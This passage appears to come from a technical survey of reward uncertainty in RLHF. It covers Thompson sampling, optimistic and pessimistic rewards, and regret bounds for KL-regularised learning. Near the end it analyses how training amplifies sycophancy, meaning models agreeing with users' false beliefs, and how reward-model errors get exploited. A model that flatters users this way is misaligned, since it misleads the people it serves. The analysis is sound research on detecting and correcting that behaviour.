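The Gibbs policy for the mean reward maximises the expected regularised value. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, and the KL penalty does not depend on it, so averaging the objective over reward functions replaces each reward with its mean. By the shortfall formula, any other policy's expected regularised value is lower by β times its divergence from this Gibbs policy. At β = 1, the shortfall is 0.030 for the optimistic policy and 0.031 for the pessimistic one. The mean is therefore the right choice when a developer will deploy the policy without learning anything further, the posterior is trustworthy, and only the average result matters.

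The optimistic rule comes from applying control as inference to an uncertain reward. The probability that a response counts as optimal is then the average of exp(r/β) over the reward posterior, which is equivalent to using the reward

r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², this is μ + s²/(2β). Uncertainty raises the reward because conditioning on optimality also changes beliefs about the reward. If the response is C and is optimal, C's reward was probably high, so at β = 1 the mean of its distribution rises from 2 to 3. The web search in the previous section looked too attractive for the same reason. Keeping the reward distribution fixed, as Levine does with the environment, gives the mean rule instead.

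This derivation also requires the reward to have a maximum that can be shifted to zero, and a normally distributed reward has no maximum. The formula for r_opt still gives a finite number, but it can no longer be interpreted literally as the probability of an event. The missing maximum matters most when β is small. At β = 0.1, the optimistic reward for C is 7, and almost all of the average comes from rewards near 12, ten standard deviations above the mean. If C's reward could not exceed 4, r_opt could not exceed 4 either.

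The pessimistic rule imagines an adversary who replaces the reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, at a price:

r_pess = min over Q of [E_Q r + β KL(Q||p)] = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For a normally distributed reward, the pessimistic value is μ − s²/(2β), whereas the optimistic value adds s²/(2β) to μ. In the example, the adversary lowers C's average reward from 2 to 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the pessimistic value is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Pessimism makes sense when a developer doubts the posterior or would accept a lower average to avoid a bad result. It also makes responses that the reward model overrates less attractive, provided the model's reward estimates for them are uncertain.

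Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were true, which here means using the Gibbs policy for that reward. A draw of 3 for C's reward gives C a probability of 0.753, and a draw of 1 gives it 0.292. Averaging over draws gives a mixture of Gibbs policies, which differs from the Gibbs policy for the average reward.

At β = 1 the average over draws is nearly the same as the mean-reward policy. Individual draws are further away and lose 0.094 of regularised value on average. At β = 0.1 even the average is very different from the mean-reward policy, which almost always gives C. Thompson sampling gives B about 17% of the time, because C's reward has roughly that chance of being below B's. A learner who can still collect comparisons would want this variety. Each draw also applies one set of weights to every prompt,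 so one with a high weight on sources will favour them everywhere, and the comparisons that follow will test whether the weight should be that high.

### The zero point matters again

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so it should not matter which response's reward is fixed as the reference point. It does not matter for the mean rule or Thompson sampling, but it does for the optimistic and pessimistic rules.

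In the example, we fixed A's reward at 0 and put all the uncertainty on C. We could describe the same beliefs by fixing C's reward at 0 and giving A and B uncertain rewards with means of −2 and −1. The optimistic rule would then add 0.5 to the rewards of A and B and nothing to C's. This has the same effect as being pessimistic about C, so C's probability would be 0.405 instead of 0.649.

To use either rule, a developer therefore has to choose a baseline for each prompt. One option is to measure every reward relative to the reference policy's average reward. The relative reward then has a variance of 0.64 for C and 0.04 for each of A and B. The optimistic rule gives C a probability of 0.603, and the pessimistic rule gives it 0.454.

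### Evidence for pessimism

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) derives the optimistic and pessimistic formulas together and uses the pessimistic one to explain several existing methods. Thomas Coste and colleagues had proposed training several reward models and combining their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. r_pess approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β falls to zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, r_pess equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

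The paper presents 1/(2β) as a principled default that developers do not need to tune, but this depends on using the same β in the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's penalty. The two coefficients serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they need not be equal and set them equal for simplicity. Developers therefore still have to decide how pessimistic to be.

The paper also recommends the normal formula for small ensembles, because estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance are unreliable. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for five models. But the normal formula can be very inaccurate at low β. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1. At β = 1, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.43 and the normal formula gives 0.60. At β = 0.1, the exact value is −0.84 and the normal formula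 gives −6.6, far below the lowest reward from any model. The paper's only plot, an illustration using a similar ensemble, shows the same failure. The rest of its support comes from derivations, and it reports no experiments.

Yang and colleagues tested such penalties using small models from before 2025. They treated the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and used its labels to train a reward model with 70 million parameters. The small model then chose the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With the small model and no penalty, the true reward eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance reduced this problem considerably, and the two penalties performed about equally well. An ensemble of reward models also clearly outperformed the single one. They varied the multiple, so the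 results support penalising uncertainty but do not test the value 1/(2β).

Neither an ensemble nor a posterior reveals an error that all its reward functions share. If they all overrate long answers, the variance for a long answer can be small, and the penalty will not help.

### The objection to control as inference

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that standard control as inference, like Boltzmann exploration, ignores how uncertain the agent's reward estimates are. The method computes its "posterior" over actions by exponentiating estimated average rewards alone, so the probability it gives an action has no general connection to the probability that the action is the best.

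The example has many actions, and the agent knows the reward for all but one. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives the same reward every time, either 2 or −2, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. Every other action gives 0.999. Trying action 2 once reveals its reward. If the agent will act many times, it should try action 2 first, keep choosing it if the reward is 2, and otherwise switch to action 1.

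The estimated reward of action 2 is 0 and that of every other action is 1, so a Gibbs policy based on these estimates rarely chooses action 2. With 100 actions, a uniform reference and β = 1, it does so about once in 270 rounds. At β = 0.1, the rate falls to about once in 2.2 million. If the true reward of action 2 is 2, each round without it loses about 1 in reward. A higher β increases exploration only by making all actions more equally likely, so the average wait before action 2 is chosen still grows with the number of actions.

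Thompson sampling does much better. Until it tries action 2, it samples a reward of 2 for that action with probability one half in each round, and tries the action when it does. Regret, the standard measure of performance, is the total shortfall in reward from always choosing the best action. If action 2 is good, the agent passes it up once on average, which adds 1 to the regret. If it is bad, the agent tries it once, which adds 3. The expected regret is therefore 2, compared with 1.5 for the best possible strategy, however many other actions there are.

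The same paper's remedy is K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. Like the optimistic rule, it averages the exponential over the posterior instead of exponentiating the average. With 100 actions, this raises the probability of trying action 2 to only 0.014 at β = 1, but to 0.99 at β = 0.1. In the paper's version of the example, K-learning's expected regret is at most 2.2. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus of s²/(2βn) to the estimated reward of an action tried n times, where s² is a constant, and changes β on a set schedule. This bonus is the optimistic correction for a normally distributed reward whose variance shrinks as 1/n. K-learning's bound on average regret matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

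O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a task in which an agent crosses a grid and earns the reward only if it moves right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. K-learning and Thompson sampling coped with large grids, while the standard method did not. Versions with neural networks gave similar results. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that control as inference works well when exploration is not the bottleneck.

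Training a language model once against a fixed reward model involves no exploration of this kind, because the reward model can score any response. The objection applies when developers choose which responses to show to labellers. Even then, a good reference policy rules out most poor alternatives, and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy's responses varied. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that adding an exploration bonus improves the guarantee only when the penalty is weak.

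### Guarantees for Thompson sampling from preferences

When feedback consists of comparisons rather than numerical rewards, a common version of Thompson sampling draws two reward functions independently from the posterior. The learner picks the best response under each, a labeller compares the two responses, and the learner updates the posterior. The two responses tend to differ where plausible reward functions rank responses differently, so the comparisons concentrate on what is still uncertain about the reward.

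*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proved the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the regret after any particular number of rounds. It also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in the reward gap rather than logistic.

For the Bradley–Terry model, Feng and Fu (2025) later proved in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. Their method uses one draw per round and compares the resulting policy with the previous round's.

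The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the drawn reward function and the true one have the same distribution. The value the drawn function predicts for its own best policy therefore equals, on average, the true value of the truly best policy. Expected regret is then the expected gap between the predicted and actual value of the policy the learner is about to use. If that gap is large, using the policy tends to produce data that correct the prediction, so large gaps cannot last long.

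This argument holds only if the true reward is drawn from the learner's prior and the samples are drawn from the exact posterior. Feng and Fu identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck of their algorithm, and the argument gives no guarantee for approximate samples.

Worst-case guarantees are harder to get than guarantees that average over the prior. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) shows that ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little in unfavourable cases. The "Feel-Good" correction multiplies the posterior by a factor that favours reward functions with a high maximum.

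In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) adapt the correction to Bradley–Terry comparisons with a linear reward. Their factor favours reward functions that score the best response far above the other response in the comparison. It therefore depends only on reward differences, which avoids the problem of the zero point. They prove that regret with d features is of order d√T, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

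That bound has large constants, including a factor of 10e^B, where rewards lie between −B and B. This factor arises because comparisons of very unequal responses reveal little about the size of the gap. With B = 2, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret, so it shows how regret grows but does not give a useful estimate of its size. In simulations with 32 possible responses, 5 to 15 features and 2,500 rounds, the method had much lower regret than earlier algorithms. It also performed well without the Feel-Good factor, so the unfavourable cases may be uncommon.

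Human labels cost more than generated text, so it may also help to skip uninformative questions. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, add normal noise to the fitted reward weights, which is much like drawing from the Gaussian approximation. Their algorithm requests a comparison only if the reward gaps under two random draws differ by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold saves labels but increases regret, and they prove that their trade-off between the two is close to the best possible.

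Regret counts every poor response during learning, but a developer may care only about the final policy. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) start from a normal prior and update it on an existing set of comparisons. They then explore by drawing two reward functions per round to collect new comparisons. After the last round, they use the most probable reward function. Their bound on the final policy's expected shortfall shrinks as the number of rounds grows and is smaller when the original labellers were more reliable.

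All these guarantees apply to learners that choose the best response or policy under each draw, without a KL penalty. The Gibbs policy for a draw approaches that behaviour as β falls to zero, but the theorems do not cover it at a fixed β.

### Choosing comparisons for large models

Computing exact posteriors is infeasible for a large network, so practical methods approximate them and often use the uncertainty directly to choose which comparisons to request. In the Google DeepMind report *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attach 100 small networks to one reward model and treat the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes sixteen responses. The system then requests a comparison of the two responses for which the predicted probability that one beats the other varies most across the small networks.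 For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, this rule chose "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard offline pipeline that used 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the policy and reward model continuously, since a version with continuous updates but no uncertainty estimates also beat the offline pipeline. The labels came from a larger reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when human labels are inconsistent. The report also projects a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation from the fitted curves.

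*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a similar approach, but with a Laplace approximation instead of an ensemble. In a much smaller language-model experiment, choosing informative pairs improved test accuracy by up to 14% over standard RLHF, averaged over three runs.

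## How much preference data is needed to learn the policy

The √T regret bounds for Thompson sampling apply to learners that pursue the highest reward without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty of fixed strength β, the target is the Gibbs policy for the true reward, which is easier to learn. Total regret can then grow only logarithmically in T, even if the learner does not deliberately explore, but the guarantees for such a learner contain constants that grow exponentially as β falls.

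### The learning problem

In each of T rounds, a random prompt arrives, the learner produces two responses, and a labeller picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model. The learner starts with N candidate reward functions, all with values between 0 and 1. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the problem is realisable. If there are infinitely many candidates, N is instead the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate closely.

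If π_t is the learner's policy in round t and J is the regularised value, the regret is

Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)].

By the shortfall formula, each term of the regret equals β KL(π_t||π*), averaged over prompts. A learner that used π* from the start would have zero regret, even though π* sometimes gives poor responses. The second response in each pair usually doesn't count towards regret, because its only purpose is to make the comparison informative.

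In the offline version, the learner receives n comparisons in advance. The question is how large n must be for the final policy's shortfall to be at most ε.

The running example has rewards up to 2, so β = 1 there corresponds to β = 0.5 on the scale of these theorems.

### The first guarantees

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, gave an early guarantee for this problem when the reward is a weighted sum of d features. In each iteration, their algorithm fits the reward to all comparisons so far and computes the Gibbs policy for that estimate. This policy generates the first response, and a second policy, the "enhancer", generates the other. The algorithm chooses the enhancer to differ from the first policy in the directions where the reward is most uncertain, while keeping β times the divergence between the two policies no larger than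 that uncertainty.

About d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons are then enough to reduce the shortfall to ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features and γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B is the maximum length of the weight vector. With ten features and B = 1, this comes to 260,000 comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1 and 26 million for 0.01.

The enhancer is hard to compute for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes such as the best of several responses from the first policy, or a response from a different training checkpoint. They also show that the second response can come from a fixed reference policy if the existing data cover the relevant responses well.

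Their rate is the usual one for learning without a KL penalty. After n comparisons, the error in the estimated reward is of order 1/√n, and they treat the shortfall as proportional to that error. Summing 1/√t over T rounds gives regret of order √T.

### Why the error counts squared

With a KL penalty, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the reward error. Suppose the learner uses the Gibbs policy for an estimate r̂, and let Δ = r̂ − r be its error. Consider the rewards r + sΔ, which move from the true reward at s = 0 to the estimate at s = 1. Let π_s be the Gibbs policy for each of them, and let g(s) be β times the log of its normalising constant. The derivative rules for log Z give

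g′(s) = E_(π_s) Δ and g″(s) = Var_(π_s)(Δ)/β.

The learner's policy π_1 has regularised value g(1) under the estimated reward, so its true value is g(1) − g′(1). The best possible value is g(0). The shortfall is therefore g(0) − g(1) + g′(1), and by Taylor's theorem this equals g″(s)/2 for some s between 0 and 1:

shortfall = Var_(π_s)(r̂ − r) / (2β).

Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser form, adapted from a 2024 paper by Heyang Zhao and colleagues, in which the shortfall is at most 1/β times the average of (r̂ − r)² under π_s. The version with the variance also shows why comparisons are enough. Comparisons leave only a constant undetermined for each prompt, and that constant does not affect the variance.

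In the running example at β = 1, if the learner knows the rewards of A and B but estimates C's reward as 1.8 instead of 2, its policy gives C a probability of 0.479 instead of 0.529, and the shortfall is 0.0050. If the estimate is 1.9, the shortfall is 0.0012, so halving the error divides the shortfall by about four. Without the penalty, the learner would pick the response with the highest estimated reward. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.1, that response may be almost 0.2 worse than the best, and halving the errors only halves this worst case.

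When the squared error falls as 1/n, the shortfall does too. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. For T = 10,000, that sum is 9.8, while the sum of 1/√t is 199.

A logarithmic bound on regularised regret doesn't contradict the known result that no algorithm can guarantee regret better than order √T in ordinary bandit problems, because the two regrets use different benchmarks. To maximise expected reward alone, a learner has to lower β as T grows, since the penalty keeps the Gibbs policy from always choosing the best response. The bound on its ordinary regret is then the sum of the regularised regret bound, of order (log T)/β, and a loss of order βT from the penalty. This sum is smallest when β is about √(log T/T), which makes it of order √T again, up to logarithmic factors.

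### Optimism and the eluder dimension

The shortfall formula involves π_s, a policy between the learner's policy and the best one. The learner has never used π_s to collect data, so a proof has to relate the error under π_s to the error on the data the learner has.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with optimism. Their learner observes a noisy reward for each response instead of a comparison. It adds a bonus to each estimate, large enough that the result is almost certainly at least the true reward, and uses the Gibbs policy for these inflated rewards. When every error has the same sign, the squared error under the learner's own policy bounds the shortfall, so π_s drops out. This gave the first regret bound of order log T without assuming that the data cover all relevant responses:

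regret of order (d_E/β) log(NT).

The eluder dimension d_E measures how often new data can surprise the learner. For a new prompt and response, the squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions is divided by the sum of a small constant and their total squared disagreement on past data. The surprise is the largest such ratio over all pairs of candidates, capped at 1, and d_E is the largest total surprise over any sequence of T rounds. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, d_E grows roughly as d log T, because new data add little surprise once past data cover their feature direction well.

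For other function classes, the eluder dimension can be very large. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, and exactly one has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0. There are N = 1,000,000 candidate reward functions, so log N is about 14. But trying one response reveals almost nothing about the others, so the eluder dimension is about a million.

### Greedy sampling

In October 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that the bonus is not necessary. In each round, their algorithm

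1. draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy,
2. obtains a label and refits the reward to all comparisons by maximum likelihood, and
3. uses the Gibbs policy for the new estimate as the next policy.

This method is called greedy sampling because it uses the estimate without adding an optimistic bonus, although the policy itself remains random. Computing such a bonus requires a search over all reward functions that fit the data, which is computationally intensive for anything more complicated than a linear model. Greedy sampling needs only the steps of ordinary RLHF.

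The proof relies on the fact that Gibbs policies cannot be too different from one another. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does the normalising constant. Therefore

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

for every Gibbs policy π, and the probabilities that two Gibbs policies give to the same response differ by at most a factor of exp(2/β). If a reward estimate has a small average squared error under one of them, its error under any other is at most exp(2/β) times as large. Data from one policy are therefore informative about all of them. Without a penalty, the best policy may put all its probability on a response that earlier policies never produced, and no such bound exists.

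In the running example at β = 1, rewards between 0 and 2 guarantee that the ratio of the Gibbs policy to the reference policy lies between 0.14 and 7.39. The actual ratios are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, so the guarantee can be quite loose.

The regret is of order log T, as with optimism. The theorem states a factor of exp(1/β), but the proof gives (1/β) exp(2/β), multiplied by the eluder dimension and log(NT/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails.

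Greedy learning also works offline. The number of comparisons that guarantees a shortfall of ε is

n = (6e/β) exp(2/β) C log(N/δ)/ε.

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under the reference policy and its frequency in the data. It is 1 if both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, and infinite if the data omit a pair that the reference policy can produce. With C = 1, β = 1, 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes about 119,000 comparisons. Reducing the shortfall to 0.001 takes ten times as many, whereas the bound of Xiong and colleagues increases a hundredfold.

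Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in simulations with six responses and β = 1. Its regret grew at about the same rate as the regret of optimistic methods and ended slightly higher. The simulated problems are tiny, and their paper includes no experiments with language models.

### Removing the eluder dimension

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proved a bound for greedy sampling without the eluder dimension. They start with a learner that observes noisy rewards and fits them by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the round-t estimate, averaged under each of the t − 1 past policies and then added up, is at most 72 log(2NT³/δ). Each past policy's probabilities are within a factor of exp(2/β) of those of π_s. Averaging over the past rounds therefore gives

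E_(π_s)[(r̂_t − r)²] ≤ 72 exp(2/β) log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

Multiplying by 1/β and summing over rounds gives a regret of order

(1/β) exp(2/β) log T log(NT/δ).

They prove a bound of the same order for Bradley–Terry comparisons, using the algorithm of Wu and colleagues.

The example with a million responses helps explain how the eluder dimension can disappear. Suppose the reference policy gives each response the same probability. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy raises the probability of the one good response less than threefold, so it still almost never appears. A learner that never finds this response and keeps the reference policy loses less than a millionth per round. At β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy gives the good response a probability of 0.998, and the same learner loses 0.31 per round. The learner therefore needs to find rare good responses only when the penalty is weak, because under a strong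 penalty the best policy hardly uses them.

### The cost of a weak penalty

The exponential factors make the bounds for greedy sampling very large at small β. The table's second column gives the limit on the ratio between a Gibbs policy and the reference. The third gives the factor in the new bounds for observed rewards and for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

| β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β) |
|---|---|---|
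| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 485 million |

Regret in each round is at most 2, because KL(π_t||π*) is at most 2/β, so a bound on total regret over T rounds is useful only when it is below 2T. With 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the bound for observed rewards, with its explicit constants, falls below 2T after about 160,000 rounds at β = 1 and about 700 trillion at β = 0.1. The offline guarantee has the same problem. At β = 0.1, it would require 78 trillion comparisons instead of 119,000 for a shortfall of 0.01.

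Developers need far less data than this. Zhao and colleagues point to large models that improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. They take this as a sign that KL regularisation makes learning efficient, but these models also started from very good reference policies, so the examples do not isolate the effect of the penalty. The theorems describe how regret grows with T but are little help in deciding how many labels to buy.

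The optimistic bound does not contain the exponential factor, so the factor is not inherent in the learning problem. Wang and colleagues prove that an optimistic method for comparisons also avoids it, with regret of order d_E/β or √(d_E T), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee only when exp(2/β) log T is below the eluder dimension. For T = 10,000, this requires an eluder dimension above 68 at β = 1 and above 4.5 billion at β = 0.1. Nobody has shown that greedy sampling needs the exponential factor, and Wu and colleagues leave the question open.

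A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows the same trade-off. They used three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, and ran each method for 5,000 rounds at values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was very weak, the greedy policy could settle on an inferior response and stop producing the data needed to correct it, and the optimistic method did better.

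### Learning only which response is best

Regularised regret requires the learner to get every probability right. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that many applications don't need this, because they use the reward model only to pick the best response. "Temperature-zero regret" is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response the fitted model ranks highest. The learner still collects its comparisons with a randomised Gibbs policy.

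The two measures can differ a lot. If a learner estimates C's reward as 1.1 in the running example, it still ranks C first, so its temperature-zero regret is zero. But its Gibbs policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.53, and the regularised shortfall is 0.095.

Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret of greedy sampling stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. Offline, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons from the reference policy, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε. The key assumption is that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. A fitted reward with the wrong top response then predicts the labels worse than the true reward by at least a fixed amount. The probability that it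 fits the sample better than the true reward falls exponentially with the sample size, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

The margin assumption makes the theorem informative only for reward classes that split into separate pieces, such as a finite list of reward functions. Two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere must have the same top response. If one can move continuously between any two members of the class, as with all weight vectors in a box, then every member has the same top response and there is nothing to learn. The proof appears to work if only the true reward is assumed to have a margin, though the constants would then depend on that reward.

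Even that weaker assumption is doubtful for text, where a good answer usually has many rewordings of almost equal quality. Kang replies that users may be unable to tell such responses apart. Confusing them also lowers quality only slightly, but the exponential rate does not follow without a margin.

The likelihood ratio also appears in the constant in the online bound. For pairwise comparisons and centred rewards between −1 and 1, this bound grows at least as fast as exp(8/β), which is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5 × 10^34 at β = 0.1. The offline bound has no such factor because the comparisons come from the reference policy.

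In simulations with six responses and β between 1/3 and 1, the temperature-zero regret per round was close to zero well before round 100. Offline, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a 1/n curve, with an R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale. Kang chose the problem by trying random seeds until the best response's reward exceeded the runner-up's by at least 0.2 on every prompt. The average gap was 1.9, so a labeller would prefer the best response to the runner-up about 87% of the time. The reward class includes a function that gives every response the same reward, so it violates the margin assumption, as Kang acknowledges.

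Temperature-zero regret measures the reward model rather than the policy that users interact with. It also rests on the assumption that the class contains the true reward. If that assumption fails, the fitted model may badly overrate the response it ranks highest.

### Preferences without a reward function

The general preference model allows cycles, which no reward function can describe, so the objective has to change. A common choice is a game between two policies. The first tries to maximise

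P(π₁ beats π₂) − β KL(π₁||π_ref) + β KL(π₂||π_ref),

and the second tries to minimise it. Each player therefore wants to win comparisons while staying close to the reference.

If the opponent's policy is fixed, a response's probability of beating it acts as a reward, and the best reply is the Gibbs policy for that reward. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy:

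π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y beats π | x)/β).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so Wu and colleagues solve for it iteratively in their simulations. They start with a policy, compute each response's win rate against it, form the Gibbs policy for those win rates, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose people prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, each 80% of the time. At β = 0.5, with the usual reference policy, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. Their win rates against this policy are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.47. B has the highest win rate because it usually beats A, the most common response. As β falls to zero, the equilibrium policy approaches equal probabilities for all three, whereas a Gibbs policy for a reward with a single best response would approach probability 1 on that response.

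Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the likelihood-ratio bounds hold for these policies too. Wu and colleagues use them to prove the first regret bound of order log T for general preferences. They measure a policy's regret against the opponent that exploits it best, which makes the proof harder because an error in the estimated preferences also changes the opponent's best reply. The constant in their bound grows as exp(9/β)/β³ and is about 130,000 at β = 1. Wang and colleagues reduce this factor to exp(3/β)/β while also removing the eluder dimension, or to exp(1/β)/β if they keep it.

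### When the true reward is outside the class

All these results assume that some candidate reward is exactly right. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption for an optimistic learner that observes noisy rewards. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the candidate for which this largest error is smallest. The regret is then of order

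(1/β) [d_E log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The second term grows in proportion to T, because more data cannot correct an error that every candidate shares. Each round may add about ζ²/β to this term. An error of ζ = 0.1 adds about 0.01 per round at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1, so the same error has a larger effect when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose the reward model in the running example can only assign B and C the same score, and that score is 1.5. The largest error is 0.5, so ζ²/β is 0.25 at β = 1. The resulting policy assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, and it loses 0.10 in every round.

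Since ζ is a worst case over all responses, a single string of gibberish whose reward every candidate gets badly wrong makes ζ large, even if no policy is likely to produce that string. The algorithm also needs the value of ζ to set its bonus, although Hong and colleagues describe a way to search over possible values. Their theorem does not cover comparisons or heavy-tailed reward errors, which they leave for future work.

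## Reward errors, minority preferences and loss of diversity

If every candidate reward shares an error, the developer trains on a flawed reward whichever one they choose. Under the Gibbs policy, any trait that covaries positively with exp(r/β) among the reference policy's responses becomes more common, even if no one wants it.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (February 2026) shows when training against a learned reward increases it. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and each of the reference policy's responses either agrees with the user or corrects them. Let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses in each group. The Gibbs policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of agreement by m_agree/m_correct, so agreement increases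 exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct.

When β is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is small, the highest scores dominate, and the group with the lower average can gain probability. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time and every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and the most flattering 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. At β = 10, agreement falls slightly, to 29.7%. At β = 1 it rises to 43%, and at β = 0.5 to 87%.

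According to the paper, the effect nearly disappears when the reference policy is confident enough to ignore the user's belief, but this is true only if β is not too small. If the reference policy agrees with the user 0.1% of the time and agreement scores 1 point higher than correction, the Gibbs policy agrees 0.3% of the time at β = 1 but 96% of the time at β = 0.1.

The bias comes from the labels. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one. Because log-odds are averaged, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If labellers favour agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.09 and correcting responses get the higher average reward.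 If the reward model does not fit the preferences exactly, agreeing responses are certain to get the higher average reward only when the average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on the error.

Labellers may prefer agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's misconception. For the second reason, the problem may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but the paper does not test this conjecture.

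To see how common the bias is, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, either as a suggested answer or as a challenge to the model's first answer. They instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Scores may differ for responses the model writes without being told to agree or correct.

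The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different model. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but that comparison pooled all prompts, so it did not test the predicted direction for each group.

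The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = β log(m_agree/m_correct)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example, λ is 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.36 at β = 0.5, and in both cases it brings agreement back to exactly 30%. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference, this one has the smallest KL divergence to the uncorrected Gibbs policy. It stops training from making sycophancy worse but leaves whatever sycophancy the reference policy already had.

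Setting λ separately for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Both versions require a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The paper does not test the correction, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

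### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Sycophancy affects common responses, but a reward model can also give enormous scores to very rare ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

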